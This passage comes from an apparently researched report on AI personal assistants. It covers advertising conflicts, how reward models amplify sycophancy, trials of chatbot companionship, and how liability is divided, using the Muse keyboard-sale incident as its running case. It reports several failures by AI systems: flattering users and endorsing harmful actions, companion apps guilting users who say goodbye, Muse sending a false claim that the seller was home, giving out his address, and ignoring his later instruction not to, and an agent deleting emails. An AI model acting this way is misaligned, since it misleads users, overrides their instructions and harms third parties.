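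Anthropic has made the broadest commitment on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) quotes the company's policy that Claude won't show sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers won't influence its responses, and that it won't include product placements users didn't ask for.

*AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concludes that language models and agents create no new data protection requirements for online advertising but may change how organisations have to meet the existing ones. A firm remains responsible for its campaign even if an agent runs it. People must be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompts, earlier conversations or inferred interests affected it. The ICO also warns that these systems may infer things a person never disclosed and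 wouldn't expect anyone to work out. Firms have to know whether such inferences helped to select an ad.

The ICO wants organisations to hold evidence of what their suppliers do with data, and not to rely only on labels or promises in contracts. That would help with personalised advertising, but less with an assistant that ranks hotels by commission in the same way for every user, because that ranking needs no personal data. Consumer law on misleading recommendations, covered in the section on regulators, fits that case better.

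### Why training rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It needs no advertiser. Developers commonly train a model on comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

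Suppose two answers are equally accurate, one agrees with the user, and people pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. The gap between their scores is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The developer next trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original chance of answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

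$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.4. A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up doing so 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal, and developers add other signals to correct for the bias, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in a model. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

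On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. In the terms used by Talebirad and colleagues, it had checked $R$ without measuring $U$.

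Later measurements show improvement from a poor start. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues reported later that year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. Strangers can be too harsh, so human judgement is an imperfect standard, but a gap that size is hard to defend in the cases involving harm.

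Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on user feedback will therefore find that users prefer the flattering version. These results come from chat models older than those behind Muse and Dots, and it is unclear how far they apply to the newer models.

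Flattery does more harm when an assistant has access to the user's accounts. A chatbot might tell a user that an angry email to the landlord is firm but fair, but the user still has to send it and has time to reconsider. An assistant can send it within the same minute. Sycophancy also makes an assistant worse at deciding when to ask the user before acting, because a model inclined to think the user is right will underestimate the chance that the user will regret the action. A second model checking the first doesn't help much if its developer trained it on the same kind of ratings.

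### Trials of emotional reliance

People can also come to rely on an assistant for company. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes reasons for this, such as that a chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money and that users needn't worry about annoying it. It is hard to tell whether this reliance leaves people better or worse off, because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot in the first place.

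*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the trials considered here. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

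The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but participants chose how long to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or loneliness may have led to heavy use. The finding about voice at high usage has the same weakness. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

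*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper by OpenAI and MIT, adds an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. It found the same link between very heavy use and signs of dependence. It also found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users can look reassuring even when a few are doing badly.

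*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group without AI. Every day for three weeks, its 183 participants either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games. The chatbot made no significant difference overall to their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in a follow-up four weeks later.

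The size of a trial limits what a null result can show. With $n$ people in each of two groups, and no adjustment for how they scored at the start, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. For the Replika trial, with about 91 people in each group, $d$ is 0.41. It could easily have missed a harm or benefit half that size. The trial by Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each type of chatbot, which gives 0.22. Neither could say much about a rare but severe harm. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, a trial with 981 participants would expect to include one such person.

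There is also evidence that AI companions can help users. De Freitas and colleagues found in controlled experiments that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos, though they mostly measured the effect over minutes or days. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Maples and colleagues found that 90% were lonely, far more than in comparable student groups, and that 3%, or about 30 people, said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't prove that the app was responsible, but it would be careless to ignore those 30 people when designing rules.

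Some companies make reliance more likely on purpose, or at least don't prevent it. An audit covered in the same review found that five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss out. In an experiment, these tactics kept people talking for longer. This evidence is more useful to a regulator than the correlations because it identifies one design choice and shows its effect on behaviour.

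### What memory and initiative add

Most of this research concerns chatbots that wait for the user to write first, but Muse and Dots can start conversations and remember earlier ones. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines how developers set up these abilities in the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both kinds stored memories and used a timer to wake the model while the user was away. Assistants used the timer to continue tasks, while companions more often used it to write about the agent's own day or to send a message for the sake of the relationship. Companions also more often stored the model's guesses about the user's feelings.

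So a company could turn an assistant into something close to a companion by changing its prompts and defaults, without the user seeing a new permission request. Muse already has built-in prompts to engage users between sessions, which are a partial step in that direction and may have led it to invent bank balances. A message about a cancelled flight serves a task the user set, while one asking how the user's evening went may be welcome but also raises the number of daily users, which the company counts.

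Feng and colleagues found that a user's refusal doesn't always restrict what the agent can do. If someone asks a companion not to message them at night, one system may block the messages in code, while another only adds the request to the model's input, so the model can still send them. Some companions stored refusals as facts about the relationship. The conversation looks the same in each case, so the user can't tell from it how their refusal was handled. As with the deleted emails in the section on unauthorised actions, a limit is more reliable if ordinary software enforces it.

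People can feel attached to an AI companion even when they know how it works. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner. The women had set the timers for its messages themselves, yet still felt that the agent had chosen to write. The study can't show how common this feeling is, because it recruited only ten people and chose them for having such relationships. But the interviews suggest that a notice saying "this is an AI" probably won't change much for people who are already attached.

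### Minors and people in crisis

Teenagers have had less time to learn what a normal friendship involves, and may be less able to recognise guilt as a sales technique. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology, 72% of 1,060 teenagers had tried an AI companion. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and in October California passed SB 243, which sets disclosure and safety requirements for them. Several families have also sued AI companies over deaths and self-harm (see the section on liability).

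Meta offers Muse only to adults, but an age limit is only as effective as the age check. OpenAI predicts age partly from usage patterns, such as when someone is active and which topics they discuss, and uses the result to keep ads away from minors. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a predictor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it flags 90 minors and 45 adults and misses ten minors. Checking identity documents would reduce both errors, but everyone would have to give a document to a company that already reads their email. A sensible compromise is to give flagged users a version without companionship features or unprompted social messages. Adults flagged by mistake would lose little, and only users who want those features back would have to prove their age.

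People in crisis also use these products in large numbers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many became distressed because of ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the response the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

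The usual remedy is for the system to encourage the person to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. This takes little effort, but a phone number alone can feel dismissive, and a person who expects that response may stop being candid. It is better for the system to give the number and continue the conversation.

A personal assistant also needs safeguards on its actions. It might carry out a series of errands for someone in crisis, each of which looks ordinary. A filter that reads one message at a time will miss the pattern. An assistant with memory could detect it, but would then have to store a guess that its user may be suicidal, which is among the most damaging inferences that could reach an employer or insurer. Contacting a relative without permission could help some users, but it could endanger those whose relative is the cause of the trouble. It would be better for users to name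 a contact while they are well and decide what the assistant may tell that person.

### Loyalty, disclosure and the charge of paternalism

A duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients would address the conflict of interest directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive data about people should owe them similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Such a duty would forbid an assistant's maker to put its own interests ahead of the user's when it designs the product or ranks options.

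An auditor could test whether commissions bias purchase advice by repeating the same request, with the same products and prices, and switching which seller pays a commission. If the assistant's choice changes more often than it does between identical runs, the commission is affecting the advice. The auditor wouldn't have to prove intent, but the company would have to provide a test version in which commissions can be changed.

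Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company can't be loyal to users while its directors owe duties to shareholders and its income depends on exploiting users' data. This problem is serious for a business funded by targeted advertising, but smaller for one funded by subscriptions or by a flat fee that is the same whatever the user buys. A duty of loyalty might therefore have its greatest effect by ruling out some business models. The duty is harder to apply to flattery, because a loyal friend sometimes encourages and sometimes disagrees, and an auditor has no simple test for which was right.

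Disclosure is easier to require but less effective. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in 2005 that people who knew of an adviser's conflict of interest didn't discount the advice enough, and that advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed the conflict. The finding about advisers may not apply to software, which has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but the finding about people receiving advice still does. A notice such as "We may earn a commission" gives a shopper very little information. An approval prompt that showed the fee on the purchase next to the best option that pays no fee would be more useful. Users see no prompt for purchases made under a standing permission, so those purchases need a rule about how the assistant ranks products.

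Most of these remedies restrict the company and leave the user's choices alone. The objection that adults should decide for themselves what advice to take, and whom or what to talk to, is therefore weak against them. A user who wants the vacuum cleaner that pays a commission can still buy it. A ban on guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye protects the user's decision to leave, and enforcing a request for no messages at night also protects a choice the user has made. Users could choose blunt or gentle feedback in the settings, so long as the gentle version doesn't get the facts wrong.

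The objection is stronger against compulsory breaks and daily limits for adults. These would override what people want because of a correlation, and they would fall hardest on isolated people, some of whom say that a chatbot has helped them. The Replika trial does not support treating companionship as inherently addictive. Instead, an assistant's social messages could be off by default, with a limit that the user sets and the software enforces. A company could also ask users some weeks later whether the contact has done them good, and judge the feature by their answers rather than by how often they replied.

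## How responsibility could be divided

Someone must build safeguards such as a cap on social messages, a check before an address goes out and a filter for hostile email, and someone must answer for them when they fail. No single party is well placed to do all of this. The developer knows the model's weaknesses from testing but can't foresee every use. The deployer chooses the default settings and connectors, but it may not understand the model and doesn't know what each user wants. Users know their own aims but know little about the risks. Third parties, such as the buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building, never agreed to be involved.

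Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm, to explain it or to make up for it, and these duties can fall on different people or companies. Even if Meta should have prevented the messages, Robb may have owed the buyer an explanation because they came from his account.

### Control, knowledge and benefit

The simplest principle is that people should answer for what they control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators have long relied on this principle because the people who carried out an activity also controlled their tools. An AI agent weakens that control, since the user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to pursue it. A person who asks an assistant to sell a keyboard sets the assistant's goal, but may not control whether it gives out an address.

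Users can also have less control in practice than they do formally. Summer Yue had the right to stop OpenClaw from deleting emails, but had to run to another computer to do it. If control alone decided responsibility, a company could avoid responsibility by moving a safeguard into a settings menu and saying the user could have switched it on.

Responsibility should depend partly on what each party knew, because someone who hides a known danger is more to blame than someone who couldn't have discovered it. A developer that finds a weakness in its model during testing and doesn't tell the start-ups renting the model should therefore answer for the resulting harm. But judging firms only by what they knew gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim not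 to have known. A better test is what a party in that position should have known. A company with millions of users has far more opportunity to discover that people misread a prompt than any one of those users does.

Those who benefit from a risky activity should also bear the losses it causes, since otherwise they will do too much of it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform. In the model, the provider gains when people delegate more, but some of the harm falls on the platform and on bystanders, so the provider invests less in safety than would be best for everyone combined.

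But who benefits is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm. The volunteers behind an open-source agent may earn nothing from it, yet their default settings affect everyone who installs it. Users benefit too. Robb wanted to avoid haggling and Meta wanted people to use Muse, and there is no obvious way to divide the blame according to those benefits.

### Consent

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that whoever accepts a service should bear much more responsibility. It uses Promise Theory, which describes a system as independent parts that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. A provider can offer something, but the recipient decides whether to take it. On this view, the model only recommends an action, the agent software accepts the recommendation and carries it out, and the user chose to rely on the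 whole arrangement. Burgess holds that once users accept the terms and conditions, they are responsible for safe use, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs.

This argument has some merit. No company can know what every user would find acceptable, and people who bear some of the consequences have a reason to choose their settings with care. Robb also knew he was trying something new. Sataua quotes him as saying, "I kind of went into it like a guinea pig."

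But consent can cover only what a person understood and had a real chance to refuse. Burgess accepts that people often agree to such terms with "only half a thought". The principle also gives an odd result for the buyer, who accepted a promise that the seller was at home. If responsibility always moved to the last person to accept something, the buyer would be at fault for believing the message. Burgess avoids this by making the agent, as a stand-in for its designer, responsible for fixing any problems that involve third parties. That seems right, but it abandons consent as the basis for responsibility when the people affected haven't consented.

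### The lowest cost of prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A precaution is worth taking when

$$B < \Delta p \times H,$$

where $B$ is its cost, $\Delta p$ is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and $H$ is the size of the harm, including harm to other people.

Suppose a million sellers a year let an assistant answer buyers on a marketplace. If no one takes precautions, one seller in 200 gets an unwanted visit, which does $500 of harm on average. That comes to $2.50 per seller, or $2.5 million in total.

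The deployer could make the assistant ask before it gives out a home address. Suppose this costs $400,000 to build and test, each seller answers two prompts a year at 25 cents per prompt, and the prompts prevent 90% of the harm. Alternatively, each seller could find the right menu and write the same rule. If that takes 20 minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $10 per seller. Some sellers will write a rule that doesn't work, so suppose this option prevents 60% of the harm.

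| | Default set by the deployer | Rule written by each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | $400,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Answering prompts | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Harm prevented | $2,250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Net result | $1,350,000 gained | $9,000,000 lost |

Even a seller who wrote a perfect rule would spend $10.50 to prevent $2.25 of harm. A user who ignores the settings menu may therefore be acting sensibly, and holding users responsible for the menu won't make many of them open it. The numbers are invented, but the size of the gap comes from sellers repeating a million times the work that the deployer does once.

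The deployer's advantage shrinks as its number of users falls. With these figures, the default isn't worthwhile for a deployer with fewer than about 229,000 sellers. A start-up with 20,000 would spend $20 per seller to prevent $2.25 of harm to each. It would do better to keep home addresses out of automatic replies altogether, which is cheap to build and only slightly less convenient.

But a deployer will compare the $400,000 with the harm it has to pay for, not with the harm it could prevent. If sellers and buyers bear all the harm, the deployer gains only a better reputation from the default. Making the party with the cheapest precaution responsible gives that party a reason to take it.

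A drawback of the principle is that the victim is sometimes the one who could most easily have prevented the harm. A buyer, for example, could spend a minute or so phoning every seller before setting out. It seems unfair to demand this of someone who has no reason to suspect a problem, so the comparison should be limited to the parties who created the risk or chose to take it. Estimates of the effort and expense involved are also easy to dispute, and a company has better data than its critics.

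### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in the 1990s.

Reed and colleagues argue that the problem is severe for AI because firms keep what they know about risks confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when one firm's work interacts with another's.

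A risk of this last sort can arise even inside one company. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. A template that saves typing is reasonable, and so is a setting that avoids a prompt for every reply. A model that writes in the seller's voice is arguably what the seller asked for. The designers of each feature could say, perhaps correctly, that theirs was harmless, but the three features together brought a stranger to Robb's door.

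Dividing the cost of harm equally doesn't solve this. The default that prevents $2.25 million of harm costs $400,000 to build. If six parties shared the harm equally (the model's developer, the start-up that offers the assistant, a cloud provider, the marketplace, a contractor who wrote the connector, and the sellers as a group), the start-up would save only $375,000 by building the default, which is less than it would spend. It would build the default if it had to pay for all the harm.

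It therefore helps if one party is responsible to users and third parties for all of the harm and then recovers part of the cost from the others. The deployer is usually the best choice. It offers the assistant under its own name, so people can find it, and it has contracts with the other firms. The person harmed shouldn't have to work out whether the fault was in the model or the connector before making a claim.

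Responsibility is harder to assign for the loop between the agents Ash and Flux. A researcher who owned neither agent set them talking, and they continued for at least nine days. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent's owner shapes its behaviour through instruction files and permissions, while the model's provider shapes it through training. Only the researcher may have wanted such a long conversation. The researcher also started it on purpose and should answer for it first, although a stranger on the internet might be impossible to trace. The easiest precaution is a default in the agent software that stops two agents after, say, 20 messages without a person taking part. Where the software has no such limit, each owner is left with their own agent's costs, because only the owner can switch it off, but the missing limit isn't the owner's fault, even if those costs are low.

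### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public blame went to the pilots.

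Similarly, the user of a personal assistant nominally supervises a system that does most things unwatched and then prompts them for a decision at an awkward moment. When people start to approve an AI's suggestions without checking them, Reed and colleagues expect firms to respond with staff training and better procedures. A person at home has no firm to provide these, so only the company that designed the prompts can do that job.

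Robb took the blame for Muse the same evening. *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, an account from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the screenshots. After waiting about 20 minutes, the buyer asked why the seller was wasting people's time if he didn't want to sell, then left and gave Robb a bad review. At 10.27 p.m. Robb wrote to apologise, saying that something had come up and that the wasted trip was his fault.

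Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* points out that nothing in the messages showed that software had written them, so the buyer could hardly have blamed anyone but the account holder. When automated messages aren't labeled, the assistant's mistakes damage the account holder's reputation. A label would have shown the buyer whom to complain about, and probably made "Yep, I'm here!" less convincing.

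### Three proposals

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, distinguished the model developer, the system deployer and the user. It suggested practices such as requiring approval for important actions and ensuring that someone can always interrupt an agent. Its main principle of responsibility was that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but it didn't settle which one. The paper appeared almost three years before Dots. OpenAI is now both the developer and the deployer of a mass-market assistant, so the user is the only other party who could be held accountable under its scheme.

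Zhang and Xu are more specific. Their main subject is whether a platform such as Amazon may refuse an agent that acts for one of its customers. They propose that an agent should earn protected access by passing a certification, which would check that it stays within the user's authority, keeps logs, limits the data it takes and stops when the user revokes access. In return, its provider would accept responsibility for it. They then set out what each party might answer for, in a table that comes to roughly this:

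| Party | Would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's authority, unsafe automation it controls, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs |
| Platform | Shutting out certified agents unfairly, or careless security of its own |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, misusing an agent to break the law, or knowingly overriding required warnings |
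| Certifier | Grossly careless or corrupt reviews, or standards left out of date after a known risk |

They base this on a principle close to Calabresi's, that responsibility should go to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, but say their model doesn't produce a unique rule. Their simulations use values they chose rather than market data, so the results illustrate the argument but can't confirm it.

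The table assigns little responsibility to the account holder. Every item in that row involves knowledge or intent, so a user who was merely careless or confused would not be responsible for anything. This fits the cost calculation well. The table's largest gap is that it has no row for the model's developer. If a start-up rents a model with a hidden flaw, the start-up is the agent provider and would be responsible for everything.

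To address that gap, Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, but also give its suppliers duties, either through contracts or by extending regulation to them. UK banks already have to get the firms that run their computer systems to promise, among other things, to disclose problems and give the regulator access. Microsoft helped pay for the research, but that is a weak reason to discount its conclusions, because they would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

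However, the "user" in their analysis is mostly a regulated firm with lawyers and some bargaining power. Someone who downloads Muse can't negotiate a disclosure clause with Meta. For a personal assistant, the deployer is the closest equivalent to the bank, and their argument makes most sense if the deployer answers for the assistant and the developer owes the deployer the information it needs.

They also suggest judging an AI by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A friend who agreed to answer Robb's messages would surely have asked him before inviting a buyer over, and wouldn't have claimed that he was at home. Muse fell short of that standard, regardless of what its permissions allowed. The standard may be too lenient for a widely used model, because a flaw in it can affect millions in the same week, while a friend's bad judgement affects one household.

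### The keyboard sale under three arrangements

In the actual sale, Meta was the developer, the deployer and, as the owner of Facebook Marketplace, the platform, so no outside company had a reason to object to how Muse behaved there. Responsibility for the address and the false message falls on Meta when judged by control, knowledge or ease of prevention. It falls on both sides when judged by benefit, and partly on Robb when judged by consent.

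The price is different. If Robb wanted Muse to haggle and didn't set a minimum, a low offer was foreseeable, and he could have prevented it in a few seconds. He also lost at most the 15 Canadian dollars he was asking.

The buyer lost more than that. 华尔街见闻 reports that the buyer drove for half an hour, so the trip took about 80 minutes, including the wait and the drive home. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $40, well above the price of the keyboard.

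Now suppose a start-up had offered the assistant and rented the model from its developer. The start-up wrote the "Allow Always" setting, so it should answer for the address. Both firms should share responsibility for the false message. The developer can train the model not to invent facts about where its user is, which helps every start-up that rents it, and the start-up can check messages before they go out. If the developer knew of this tendency and didn't disclose it, it should bear more of the responsibility. If it clearly warned the start-up and the start-up did nothing, the start-up should bear most of it.

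If Robb had installed OpenClaw himself, he would have made most of the choices that Meta made for him, so most of the responsibility would be his. The software project would still be responsible for describing its defaults honestly and fixing faults it knows about. If volunteers had to pay for every misuse, they would probably stop publishing the software.

| What went wrong | One company, as with Muse | Start-up with a rented model | Agent installed by Robb |
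|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a low price | Robb, if he set no minimum | Robb, if he set no minimum | Robb |
| Giving out the address | Meta | The start-up | Robb, and the project if it hid the risk |
| "Yep, I'm here!" | Meta | The start-up and the developer | Robb, and the developer of a rented model |
| The buyer's lost evening | Meta | The start-up, which may recover part from the developer | Robb |

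In the last column, the buyer depends on finding Robb and on his willingness to pay. An agent could also keep running after its owner has died or disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this with maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. The paper suggests giving ownerless agents a limited legal status, so that a court could take their funds or halt their software. This might help with an agent that earns its own money, but it would do little about one on a home computer, which has almost nothing to seize and usually has an owner who is easy to find.

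### Whether prompts and warnings shift responsibility

Meta's response to the keyboard sale relies on the permission Robb had given. According to EconoTimes, David Singleton said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That may be accurate, but Robb objected to what the setting allowed, because he had expected permission to answer questions to be separate from permission to invite someone over.

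Some prompts do shift responsibility to the user, and should. If an assistant shows a passenger the date, the airport and a $90 charge, and the passenger approves a flight on the wrong day, the mistake is the passenger's. The prompt described the particular action, the passenger could refuse it without losing anything, and the loss falls on the person who agreed. "Allow Always" shifted much less responsibility, because Robb was approving messages that nobody had written yet, to people he hadn't met. By his account, he didn't know that one of them would contain his address.

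Zhang and Xu would require separate confirmation for high-risk actions, including messages that materially affect third parties. Under that rule, Robb's blanket permission couldn't have authorised the visit. By his account, he also did none of the things that would make an account holder responsible under their table.

If every prompt moved responsibility to the user, companies would also have an incentive to add more prompts, since each one would protect them at almost no cost. In the earlier example of an assistant that sends 40 prompts a week, the trivial prompts raised the expected harm remaining after the serious prompt from $2 to $16, because the user stopped reading carefully. Under such a rule, the company would pay none of that $16, so it would have good reason to keep the trivial prompts even though they make users less safe.

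A user's instructions can fail even when the user understands the danger. Chatbots Behaving Badly relays Robb's claim that he afterwards told Muse not to share his address, tested this with friends, and found that it still shared the address. If that is true, more warnings wouldn't have helped him, because he already knew the risk and had made his wishes clear but still lacked control.

According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. This suggests that a better prompt was possible and fairly easy to make, which strengthens the case for holding Meta responsible for the original failure. Treating the change itself as an admission of guilt would be a mistake, though, because it would give companies a reason to leave bad prompts alone.

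Users should keep some responsibility. Someone who uses an assistant to harass people, or switches off a specific warning after seeing what it was for, has made a real choice. But users can accept risks only for themselves. Even if Robb had read a perfectly clear prompt with full attention, he would have been deciding only whether he was willing to have a visitor, and the buyer would still have driven half an hour to an empty flat.

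## Who pays when an assistant causes harm

The buyer who drove half an hour to Matt Robb's empty flat may deserve compensation for the lost evening, but would struggle to get it in court. Anyone seeking compensation needs someone to sue, a kind of loss that the law covers, and enough evidence. Courts have barely begun to apply these requirements to assistants. When a US appeals court ruled on an AI shopping assistant in August 2026, it found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith, 2026).

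Suppose a user in Leeds asks an assistant to book a hotel in Edinburgh for the second weekend in August, refundable and for no more than £500. The user once gave it standing permission to pay for travel with a saved debit card. It books a non-refundable suite for the wrong weekend at £900, and the hotel won't return the money. Under English law, the user's options are roughly these:

| Route | Claim against | What the user must show | Likely result |
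|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the hotel | The hotel | It knew, or should have known, that the booking was a mistake | Fails |
| Contract for the assistant | The company that sold it | The assistant or the company's care fell below the legal standard and caused the loss | The best chance |
| Negligence | That company or the model's developer | Carelessness, and a kind of loss that negligence law covers | Doubtful, since the loss is only money |
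| Product liability | The maker | A defect that caused injury or damaged property | Fails |
| Payment rules | The user's bank | The user did not consent to the payment | Probably fails |

### Whether the booking binds the user

In law an agent is normally a person who acts for another, so an assistant doesn't qualify. American statutes treat it as a tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The statutes don't settle when an assistant's mistake counts as its user's act.

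Under the Uniform Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a shop's software can cancel the purchase if the software gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly and they haven't benefited from the goods. This helps someone who types 10 instead of 1, but it doesn't clearly help someone whose own assistant made the error. A shop whose checkout has a confirmation page can also argue that the page gave the assistant a chance to correct the error.

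English judges would look at how the booking appeared to the hotel, which had no way of knowing about the £500 limit. A model law from the UN's trade law commission, which countries can choose whether to adopt, takes a similar approach. Reed and colleagues explain that it would hold the user to an automated transaction unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, a hotel would have no reason to suspect a problem with one booking for a £900 suite, but it would if it received twelve identical bookings within a minute.

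That test becomes harder to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, found that he had not known of any mistake, and let the trades stand. But no programmer decides in advance how a language model will answer each offer, so the case gives little guidance on a bad bargain between two assistants.

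The simplest remedy is the ordinary consumer right to cancel an online purchase. If an assistant buys a £900 television online, a UK consumer can normally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, paying only to send it back. Hotel bookings for particular dates are exempt, so an assistant's mistakes with travel and tickets are more likely to cost the user money than its mistakes with ordinary goods.

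Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. A tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

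People cite the case for more than it decided. It concerned negligent misrepresentation, not whether software can make a contract, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also belonged to the business. The message "Yep, I'm here!" was also a false statement that somebody relied on, but a court would first have to decide whether a man selling a keyboard owes a buyer the same care that an airline owes its passengers.

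### What the company's terms can exclude

The user's best claim is against the company that sold the assistant. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The company can't exclude or limit its liability for failing to meet these standards. If it provides a service, it must use reasonable care and skill. It can't exclude that duty either, but it may be able to cap its liability at an amount above the price of the service, if the cap is fair.

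An assistant has features of both digital content and a service. If it counts as digital content, the user in Leeds only has to show that a decent assistant wouldn't have ignored a clear date and price limit. If it counts as a service, the user also has to show carelessness, and a fair cap could reduce the damages. Either way, the best evidence is a record of the original request, which the company probably holds. The company would reply that its terms tell users to check bookings and that the user gave it a permission with no spending limit. Someone with a free assistant has a weaker claim, because the Act's rules on digital content mostly depend on payment.

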